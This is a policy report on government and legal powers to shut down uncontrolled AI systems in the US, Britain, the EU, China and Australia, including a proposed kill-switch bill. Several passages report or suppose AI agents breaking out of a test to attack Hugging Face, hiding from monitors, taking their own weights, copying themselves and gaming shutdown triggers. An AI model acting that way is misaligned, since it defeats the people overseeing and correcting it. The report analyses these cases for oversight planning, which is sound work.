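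Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the act to restrict AI at all. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that President Biden exceeded the act in parts of his order on AI. The LawAI memo finds it legally dubious to argue that the act covers only production and not restriction. According to a Lawfare analysis, the answer depends on exactly what the government demands. The analysis also notes that Congress had last extended the act through September 2026, so using it after that would require another renewal.

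Even read narrowly, the act could help people respond to an emergency. One section lets the president demand information, which might include where a developer keeps its weights. Another protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under a plan the president has approved. Rival developers and cloud companies could use such a plan to agree in advance how to search for a stolen model. The government could also claim priority for cloud computing in a crisis, or set up a reserve of outside experts. That reserve had no active units when LawAI wrote about it.

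Federal powers over electricity are poorly suited to shutting down an AI system. The Energy Department can order utilities to generate or deliver power in an emergency, and it can order steps to protect the grid if the president declares a grid security emergency. An agent attacking power stations might justify an order to protect the grid, but an agent extorting money from hospitals probably wouldn't. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity fast enough, and backup generators might keep it running.

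They consider going through the courts more realistic. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side first, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. The Justice Department would still need someone to name in the order, a legal claim against them and evidence of urgent harm. The claim could be difficult to make if the only party able to stop the agent is a data centre operator that has done nothing wrong. A warrant avoids part of that problem because it lets investigators seize the machines or, as in the PlugX clean-up, act on them remotely. Government lawyers could draft both kinds of application before an emergency and fill in the names later.

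Free speech law is another possible obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, but that restricting access to a model through its programming interface would be a prior restraint. Courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government orders that block speech before it happens. Mark and Scher also argue that only Congress can authorize such restrictions. The free speech objection seems much stronger for a chatbot with millions of users than for an agent that is breaking into hospitals, because a judge would probably treat the break-ins as conduct rather than speech.

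### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government worried users could find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and also worked on other companies' models, according to Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*.

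Export controls normally stop goods, software or technical knowledge from reaching particular countries or people. The Commerce Department can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. It has done this fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

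The letter relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify restrictions on every foreigner in the world.

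Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. Anthropic's customers never receive the model file, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress is considering a separate bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that export rules don't treat showing someone an ordinary program's machine-readable code as a release of its source code, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why access to a model should be treated more strictly. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal authority plausible. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to have the order struck down.

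The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. That day another developer said it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Officials had by then used both orders and requests to restrict models. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Maldonado, the government presented its evidence verbally and published no standard for imposing or lifting the order. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that five senators were still asking in August which standards and legal powers the administration meant to use.

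Both models went offline within hours of the June order, which is encouraging evidence that an export order can work quickly. But that order addressed possible misuse by people, and export orders are poorly suited to a loss of control. A similar letter to OpenAI in July would have barred foreigners from using the internal model, but it would not clearly have required the company to stop its agents. Export rules also generally exempt anything already published, so they offer little help with open-weight models.

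### Who would be in charge?

These powers belong to different parts of the government. The Commerce Department handles export licences, the Energy Department handles grid emergencies and the Justice Department goes to court. Only the president can proclaim a threat of war. Someone would have to decide which of them acts first.

The obvious candidate to order a shutdown is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Their main task is coordinating federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI and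 Americans benefit from it. They are also supposed to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups.

None of this amounts to authority to command an emergency response. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the group would have, and the group has no statutory authority of its own. Clayton could help by calling the right people together and briefing the president, but an official who holds one of the existing powers would have to give the order.

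A November 17 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged Clayton to bring together AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter called his group the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is the name of a separate Justice Department unit. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) had described that unit earlier in the month. Because of this confusion over names, a company reporting an escaped model could easily call the wrong group.

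An amendment proposed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have required one federal department to plan how to work with AI developers and computing providers in a national security crisis, and to identify gaps in its own powers. Every department with a role in a shutdown could usefully do the same.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of shutdown orders. The department would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect essential services from hackers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026.

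The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and annually after that.

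The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Anthropic would not have been covered for it when Commerce sent its letter if "such technology" means that particular model, but probably would have been if the phrase means the company's large models as a group. CISA could settle this by rule, but a new company with a powerful first model and no earlier sales might still not be covered.

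Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop a system's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, but the bill doesn't oblige it to require them.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident. The first is sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The third is a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. One example is a system obtaining its own weights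 without permission. All four exclude red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and "other structured testing".

The last category does not require any harm. Read literally, it could cover a coding agent that cheats to make its work look finished, even if nobody has lost control of it under the international definition. The advantage of this breadth is that Homeland Security could act as soon as a model copied its weights without permission. The department could issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", so a narrow definition would force it to wait for deaths or damage.

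Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which is also California's normal limit. The secretary of homeland security could order any of the four stop actions, in proportion to the incident, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records, warn affected customers as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would verify its compliance through audits, inspections or other technical evidence. Such a check seems well worth having, because OpenAI believed it had stopped all work on one model family in July and then found another version.

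A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A $20 million fine is about two weeks' revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, and three and a half hours' revenue for one earning $50 billion. Officials would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine, so a company that refused to stop its system might not pay for some time. The attorney general could sue for faster relief, but that would again depend on the courts. The bill would also forgive violations caused by a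 technical defect if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but it could excuse a company whose off switch failed in a real emergency.

### Would the bill have covered the July break-in?

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the June order and the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill text Lieu posted is time-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI publicly admitted its part. The bill's definitions fit the incident badly, perhaps because the drafters didn't yet know about it.

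Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests two arguments OpenAI could make against coverage under the bill. The agents were taking a hacking test, and the bill excludes structured testing. Most of the agents also ran on a model OpenAI had never offered to anyone outside the company.

The testing argument looks weaker for events after July 8, when the agents reached the internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, so the break-in there is hard to describe as part of a test. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks when they attacked.

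Whether an order could reach the unreleased model depends on how the bill is read. The bill defines a covered technology only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, whether or not anyone has released it. OpenAI sells access to other large models, so it could be a covered company because of them, and an order could then reach its internal model if that model was expensive enough. On the opposite reading, which the words "makes such technology available" support, a company is covered only for the particular technology it offers to others. Under either reading, an order could still reach the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, since that model was public, but they were only about 5% of the total.

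Homeland Security would have a good case that its authority covers the break-in, but it shouldn't have to argue this during an emergency. Congress could remove most of the doubt by specifying that the testing exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment and that internal models are covered.

Even if coverage had been clear, a shutdown order would have come late. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on July 19, its report would have been due on August 3, after it had shut down the last known version. If the June 27 alert counted as awareness, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. The duty to maintain a working off switch might have helped more, because OpenAI would probably have needed a better list of its models to comply. Such a list could have shortened the ten days it spent stopping them.

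The June order doesn't match the bill's terms any better. A person who tricks a model into writing attack code is misusing it, and the model isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own. If Amazon's researchers found the weakness through structured testing, the exclusion would apply to them too. Homeland Security might therefore have found no covered incident, leaving Commerce to use export law again.

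### Copies in other hands

A shutdown order under the bill would bind a covered company but would not directly reach copies held by others. Suppose Homeland Security had this power in the Brown University example, where a mid-sized firm runs a rogue agent in a rented data centre. An order to the developer wouldn't stop that agent. The firm is unlikely to have earned $500 million from the agent, so the department couldn't order the firm to shut it down either. The data centre operator only rents out space and power, so it probably doesn't operate an AI system in the bill's sense. Officials would still have to ask for help or go to court.

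A large cloud company that sells access to other developers' models might meet the revenue test itself. Officials could then send it a separate order if they knew which copies it ran. Neither a thief nor someone running a downloaded model at home would be covered. Maldonado similarly argues that shutdown powers in general work fully only on closed models that a company hosts, so any required evaluation of open-weight models has to come before release.

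The bill could affect such releases indirectly. It requires a covered company to be able to stop inference of its technology, but a company can't stop other people from running copies of published weights. If CISA applied the rule to every copy, large companies could no longer legally publish the weights of their most expensive models. If it applied the rule only to copies the company runs, companies could still publish weights, and the published copies still couldn't be recalled. The bill requires CISA to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but doesn't specify which copies the rule covers.

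### Is a new law necessary?

Supporters of the bill argue that the government shouldn't have to improvise. Lieu's office says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that no law guarantees developers can shut their systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to car brakes, which let people drive faster. The press release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Voters may be less united on whether a cabinet secretary should be able to order a shutdown.

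Even without such a law, Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and OpenAI stopped its own agents in July. But neither company wanted the dangerous activity to continue. A company that believed its system was safe, or that expected to lose billions of dollars, could challenge an export order on any of the grounds that Mayer Brown lists. Clearer authority would be most useful against such a company, and a requirement to build and maintain off switches would help even with companies that cooperate.

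Much of the published criticism concerns the June order rather than the bill, but some applies to both. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that all software has flaws and asks whether the government will use a kill switch each time someone finds one in an AI model. The bill is narrower than the June order here, since a flaw alone isn't a covered incident. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) objects that the government has only blunt tools. The bill's milder steps would partly address this objection if CISA adopted them.

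Maldonado wants companies to receive written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government restricts a model. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals were among the users who lost Fable 5 without warning in June. Maldonado also wants officials to show that the dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models, since a ban would otherwise push users towards those. Both proposals make sense for a model that people might misuse, but they fit a runaway agent less well. The harm comes from that particular agent, whether or not similar models are available elsewhere, and advance notice would give it more time to spread. A better law might therefore have a separate, faster procedure for systems that nobody can control.

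At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls, which should help the bill's chances. The bill competes for attention with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on AI oversight that has become caught up in a dispute over whether federal rules should override state ones.

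## What powers and plans do Britain, the European Union, China and Australia have?

Britain, the European Union, China and Australia all have laws that could help to stop an uncontrolled AI system, but none is designed to do so within hours. The EU can tell a developer to recall a model but can't switch off a machine. China can cut electricity and networks in a chosen area, and Australia can give orders to the owners of critical infrastructure. Britain would have to improvise under a general emergency law, and its Parliament has debated in 2026 whether to add a specific power.

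### Britain's general emergency law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. These can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including seizing property, banning an activity or ordering a company to switch off its machines. Emergencies include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, energy, money or communications. An AI system that was shutting down hospitals would qualify, but one that was stealing defence secrets might not, because the national security part of the definition covers only war and terrorism.

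The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven days if Parliament has not approved them.

In theory, a minister could order a shutdown on the first day of an emergency. But no government used these powers in the act's first 20 years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and lawyers would have to write the regulations while the AI system was still running. The powers also do not prepare data centres in advance, so an operator could receive a lawful order and have no way to check that it was genuine. In September 2025 and again in 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, drew attention to gaps in the government's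 powers.

### Alex Sobel's last-resort clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would update the rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12, which would add "last-resort powers" to the bill. ControlAI, the campaign group behind *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with Sobel on the proposal, and 11 other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

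The clause in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would let a cabinet minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network. The failure would also have to pose a "catastrophic risk", which means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

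This definition has a big advantage over the American emergency powers because it covers AI systems acting "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". The minister wouldn't need to know whether a foreign government, a criminal or nobody was directing the system, a question that held up the players in RAND's exercise on rogue agents. The definition would also cover a disaster that hadn't happened yet, if it were reasonably likely.

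Other parts of the definition could exclude the cases that matter most. Under the clause, an AI system is "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. The rogue agent in the Brown University example worked for a single mid-sized firm in a rented data centre, so it would probably fall outside the definition, as would an internal model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The minister couldn't avoid this limit by shutting down the whole building, because the definition of an emergency uses the same words.

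The failure must also affect a "relevant" network. A Liberal Democrat MP complained that the bill leaves out retail, manufacturing and local government, according to the debate transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The MP said the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. If an AI agent attacked another carmaker in the same way, a minister might have no last-resort power unless the damage reached a service the bill covers.

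The most useful part of the clause may be what it would require before an emergency. Data centres that train or run AI would have to:

- install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order
- keep a secure communication channel for the minister
- hold regular exercises
- report on the incident and fix its causes before restarting

Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The clause would therefore cover an operator that refuses to help, which is where the Brown example becomes difficult.

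After giving a shutdown order, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials stepped in themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to change or cancel their requirements and award compensation. The clause gives this right only to operators that officials have acted against, so an operator that obeyed the original order at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, although it has the better claim to compensation.

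New clause 12 also wouldn't create the power by itself, because it says only that regulations "may" confer it. A future government could decide not to write those regulations. They would come under clause 29 of the bill, which the minister Kanishka Narayan called the key pillar of the bill's "future-proofing powers", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026).

A shutdown order could also do a lot of unintended damage. In the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. She had spent seven years asking how much the government depends on them and found that nobody in government tracks it. A minister who closed one of their data centres would struggle to predict which public services would stop.

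The Commons debated the clause on June 16, 2026, and passed the bill the same day without it. MPs voted on other amendments, including one to require a strategy for relying less on foreign technology. They rejected it by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

### The Lords amendment and the government's reply

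Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords with an amendment to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and also data centres if national security was at risk. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure.

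The British government rejected the "kill switch" idea in September. The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in the UK wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government's opposition makes the proposal unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would give people little protection, since the decisive systems would be built in America.

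This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop a superintelligence, but a weaker one against having a switch at all. The Cabinet Office was discussing blocking access to models, while new clause 12 is about machines. Sobel told MPs that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, so some copies of an escaped system could easily end up there. American officials would then need Britain to act, and the British government would be embarrassed if it had to reply that the matter was best dealt with elsewhere.

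### What British ministers want instead

In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that British ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. That sounds similar to the proposal they rejected a week later.

The bill would already let ministers issue national security directions, which are orders to the organisations it regulates. These would include data centre operators, so a minister might be able to order one to disconnect a tenant's machines. In the Lords, the government proposed extending these powers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains a new kind of direction for cases where an organisation's use of somebody else's goods or services could threaten national security. For example, a minister could order a power company to stop using,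 disable or remove a product, wherever its supplier was based.

Applied to AI, this power would cover a model's customers. A government could use it to remove a dangerous model from the electricity system, but the model would still be running.

The government's procedure for giving directions is better suited to emergencies than its choice of target. The minister would normally consult both the organisation and its supplier, but only as far as is reasonably practicable, and not at all if that would harm national security. Before the minister could give directions to a new type of organisation, both Houses would need to approve regulations. In urgent cases, the regulations could take effect immediately but would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. The recipient would get a "reasonable period" to carry out each action, and the minister could decide that an hour was reasonable.

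On October 19 the British government proposed another amendment, intended to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. It will need further regulations and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the new clause as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. An AI developer could count as a critical supplier to an energy company that uses its model.

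Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and may get them later if it makes demands on their developers. Smith cites GovAI research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures are a reason to keep the inspections light. They are less relevant to emergency powers, which a government would rarely use.

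An inspection power could still help in an emergency, because officials would know whom to call and might already have tested the model. The bill's schedule left little time to discuss this. The Lords began their committee stage on September 1, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). By late October the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, and the debate on the new clause was due on October 26.

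### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that mentions recalling a general-purpose AI model. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and the act's code of practice lists loss of control as one of them.

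Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Commission's AI Office would normally begin a case by gathering information. It can demand documents from the developer, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The office can then evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, and may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Otherwise it can request that the developer restrict or recall the model. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

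The developer also has a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond, which is far too long when a system is still spreading.

The Commission could go faster, because the structured dialogue is optional and Article 93 requires an evaluation only for requests to reduce a risk. EU product law, which the act borrows here, also lets officials make an urgent decision first and hold the hearing afterwards. A recall request within a day therefore looks legally possible, but the Commission would be relying on exceptions at every step, which a developer's lawyers could contest.

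Even a fast request would only work if it reached somebody who could stop the system. Article 93 applies to the developer, so it wouldn't bind a data centre operator or a thief with a stolen copy. The act also largely leaves out models that a company is still researching or testing before release, which probably excludes the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The act defines recall in terms of AI systems, so there is some doubt about what recalling a model means. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own download page and truthfully report that it had done everything it could.

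National authorities have a separate power over AI systems that present a risk. They can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system within 15 working days, or much sooner if they choose. They are also closer to the data centres. But this power too is product regulation, and an official who wanted to disconnect a data centre immediately would probably do better to use the country's own emergency or criminal law.

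A developer could challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless the court suspended it. So the EU's power is a reasonable way to remove a dangerous product from sale when its developer delays, but a poor way to stop an agent that is already copying itself.

### China's emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan, published in February 2025, includes AI security incidents among the emergencies it covers. This brings them under the country's ordinary emergency management system, with its duty officers and chains of command. Britain and Australia have comparable systems, but China has explicitly listed AI in its plan.

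The plan builds on the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, which divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. These phases roughly match the stages Gruetzemacher proposes for an AI emergency, although Gruetzemacher separates containing a system from removing it, to avoid leaving dormant copies behind.

Chinese officials already have strong powers for the third phase. In emergencies that threaten public security, the law lets them control the electricity supply in a particular area and, where necessary, networks and communications. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network traffic in a region if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Cutting off a building would be easier in China than in the United States, because three state-owned companies run most of China's networks.

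China's 2023 rules let regulators order a company to suspend a generative AI service in serious cases. Many providers must also register their algorithms before offering such a service to the public, which gives officials a list of companies to call. The 2023 rules don't cover systems that a company uses only internally.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, so it doesn't create powers. Its second version, from September 2025, pays more attention to the risk of people losing control of AI. It recommends grading risks by severity and keeping the final say over AI systems with people. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 1, 2026, commit the state for the first time to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI risks. They contain no special procedure for shutting down a rogue system.

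China's national plan doesn't set out a trigger for an AI emergency or explain how officials would find every copy of a model, though secret plans may. The state's broad powers also stop at the border, while Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and GLM are on computers all over the world. A company that thought an order was mistaken would have little protection. It could ask for an administrative review or sue afterwards, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so they are unlikely to overrule the leadership on security.

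### The case for an Australian AI crisis plan

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework sets out in advance which minister and agency lead in each kind of crisis, such as a cyberattack, a pandemic or a bushfire. It is a policy document, so it coordinates officials but gives them no new legal powers. Under the existing arrangements, officials could treat an AI emergency as a cyber incident, unless it was an accident that involved no intrusion.

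Australia's strongest powers are in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. If an incident seriously threatens critical infrastructure and no other law offers a practical response, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to order a company to take a particular action or stop taking one. The company must first have proved unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. For cyber incidents, the country's signals intelligence agency can, as a last resort, operate directly on the company's systems if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

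The act covers the many data centres that store or process important data for governments or other critical infrastructure. This is closer to a working last-resort power than anything in force in Britain. But a small data centre with no such customers might fall outside it, and an AI system that was paying its bills and hadn't yet harmed anything would be hard to describe as a serious incident.

A separate law from 2020 allows the government to declare a national emergency. The declaration mostly helps ministers bypass paperwork and does not give them a general power to give orders to companies.

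Australia needs an AI crisis plan more for practical coordination than for legal authority. None of the leading developers is Australian, so the people who know the model best would be in another country and often asleep. At 6 p.m. in Sydney in July, it is 1 a.m. in San Francisco. A plan could list engineers who can be reached at that hour, name cloud operators in Australia who can isolate machines, and specify whether the cyber security coordinator or someone else is in charge. Australia's AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025, could supply experts.

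The plan should also cover the sudden loss of AI services. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Australian users lost access along with everybody else. A foreign government could cut off access again for good reasons, and Australian hospitals would have no say in the timing.

Australia could sensibly rely on the United States to stop American models if all the copies stayed in America. If some were running in Sydney, only Australian officials could lawfully order the operator to disconnect them, and they would be better off having the operator's contact details in advance. An annex to the existing cyber plan would probably be enough, and it would cost very little.

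### Who may order what

The speeds in this table are estimates based on each procedure, because no government has used these powers against an uncontrolled AI system. None of these powers resembles the proposed American AI Kill Switch Act, which is aimed at large AI companies and their own off switches.

| Power | Who may order what | Against whom | How quickly | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act (in force) | Ministers: almost any necessary measure, including shutdown | Anyone in the UK | Possibly the same day, if the regulations are already drafted | Parliament within seven days; courts |
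| Britain: new clause 12 (proposed; the Commons passed the bill without it) | A cabinet minister: shutdown of data centres or AI systems | Mainly data centre operators | Within hours, once regulations and equipment exist | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court if officials step in |
| Britain: directions about suppliers (proposed by the government) | A minister: stop using, disable or remove a product | Organisations that provide essential services | Possibly hours in urgent cases | Parliament within 28 days for urgent regulations; courts |
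| EU: AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | The Commission: restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The model's developer | Usually weeks; perhaps a day if urgent | EU courts |
| China: emergency and cybersecurity laws (in force) | Authorities: control power and networks in an area | Utilities, network companies and others in the area | Probably hours | Administrative review or lawsuit, with little independence |
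| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (in force) | Home affairs minister: authorise orders to act, or intervention by the signals agency | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Probably hours to days | Courts, on whether the order was lawful |

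## Can the decision be fast without being careless or open to abuse?

Most governments would need between a few hours and a few days to use the powers they have. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the AI system copies itself. As an illustration, suppose ten copies are running when the alarm comes and their number doubles every six hours. After 48 hours there would be 2,560 copies, if the system could find enough hardware. The table shows the results for other delays at the same growth rate.

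| What happens before the stop | Time | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| A company pauses its agents under rules like OpenAI's new ones | 1 hour | 11 |
| A company obeys a government letter, as Anthropic did in June 2026 | About 4.5 hours | 17 |
| Ministers hold an emergency meeting | 12 hours (assumed) | 40 |
| A judge issues an order | 24 hours (assumed) | 160 |
| Officials consult the company and other departments | 48 hours (assumed) | 2,560 |
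| A regulator moves as fast as US aviation officials did in 2019 | 3 days | 40,960 |

Delays add up when officials take these steps one after another. A ministers' meeting followed by a court order would take 36 hours, and by then there would be 640 copies.

Six hours is a pessimistic doubling time. It might fit a system that kept finding powerful servers, but suitable servers would soon run out. A worm on household devices that doubled every three days would go from ten copies to only 16 in 48 hours, and a minister could wait until the next day to decide. Responders should therefore estimate the growth rate early, for example by counting the known copies twice, a few hours apart.

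### How the June order used its time

The US order against Anthropic's models came about a day after the first warning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11, and that the officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The deadline passed, and the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

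The government saved time by not explaining its directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details about the security concern. Restoring access to Fable 5 took 19 days, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

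Aviation regulators have handled this better. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned the aircraft three days after its second fatal crash. It was the last major regulator to act, two days after China's, but it still acted before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could complete their flights. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had worked out which repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Officials stopped the planes on preliminary evidence and demanded much better evidence before letting them restart, and an AI regulator could do the same.

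### Circuit breakers and escalation

A circuit breaker saves the most time because it triggers without anyone having to decide, and operators can reset it quickly once they have investigated. This makes it suitable for accidents, for which Gruetzemacher recommends it. A system that resists may learn what limit triggers the breaker and stay just below it, so officials would need Gruetzemacher's step-by-step escalation instead.

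In the first few minutes, responders may not know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. Disconnecting one facility is a sensible first step in either case. Reconnecting it after 15 minutes is more dangerous, because that would be fine after an accident but would release a hostile system. Somebody should therefore rule out resistance by the system before reconnecting the facility.

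Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power across a country, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. An exception might be justified if people could no longer carry out containment themselves. But engineers could hardly test such a trigger, and an attacker would have a strong reason to look for it.

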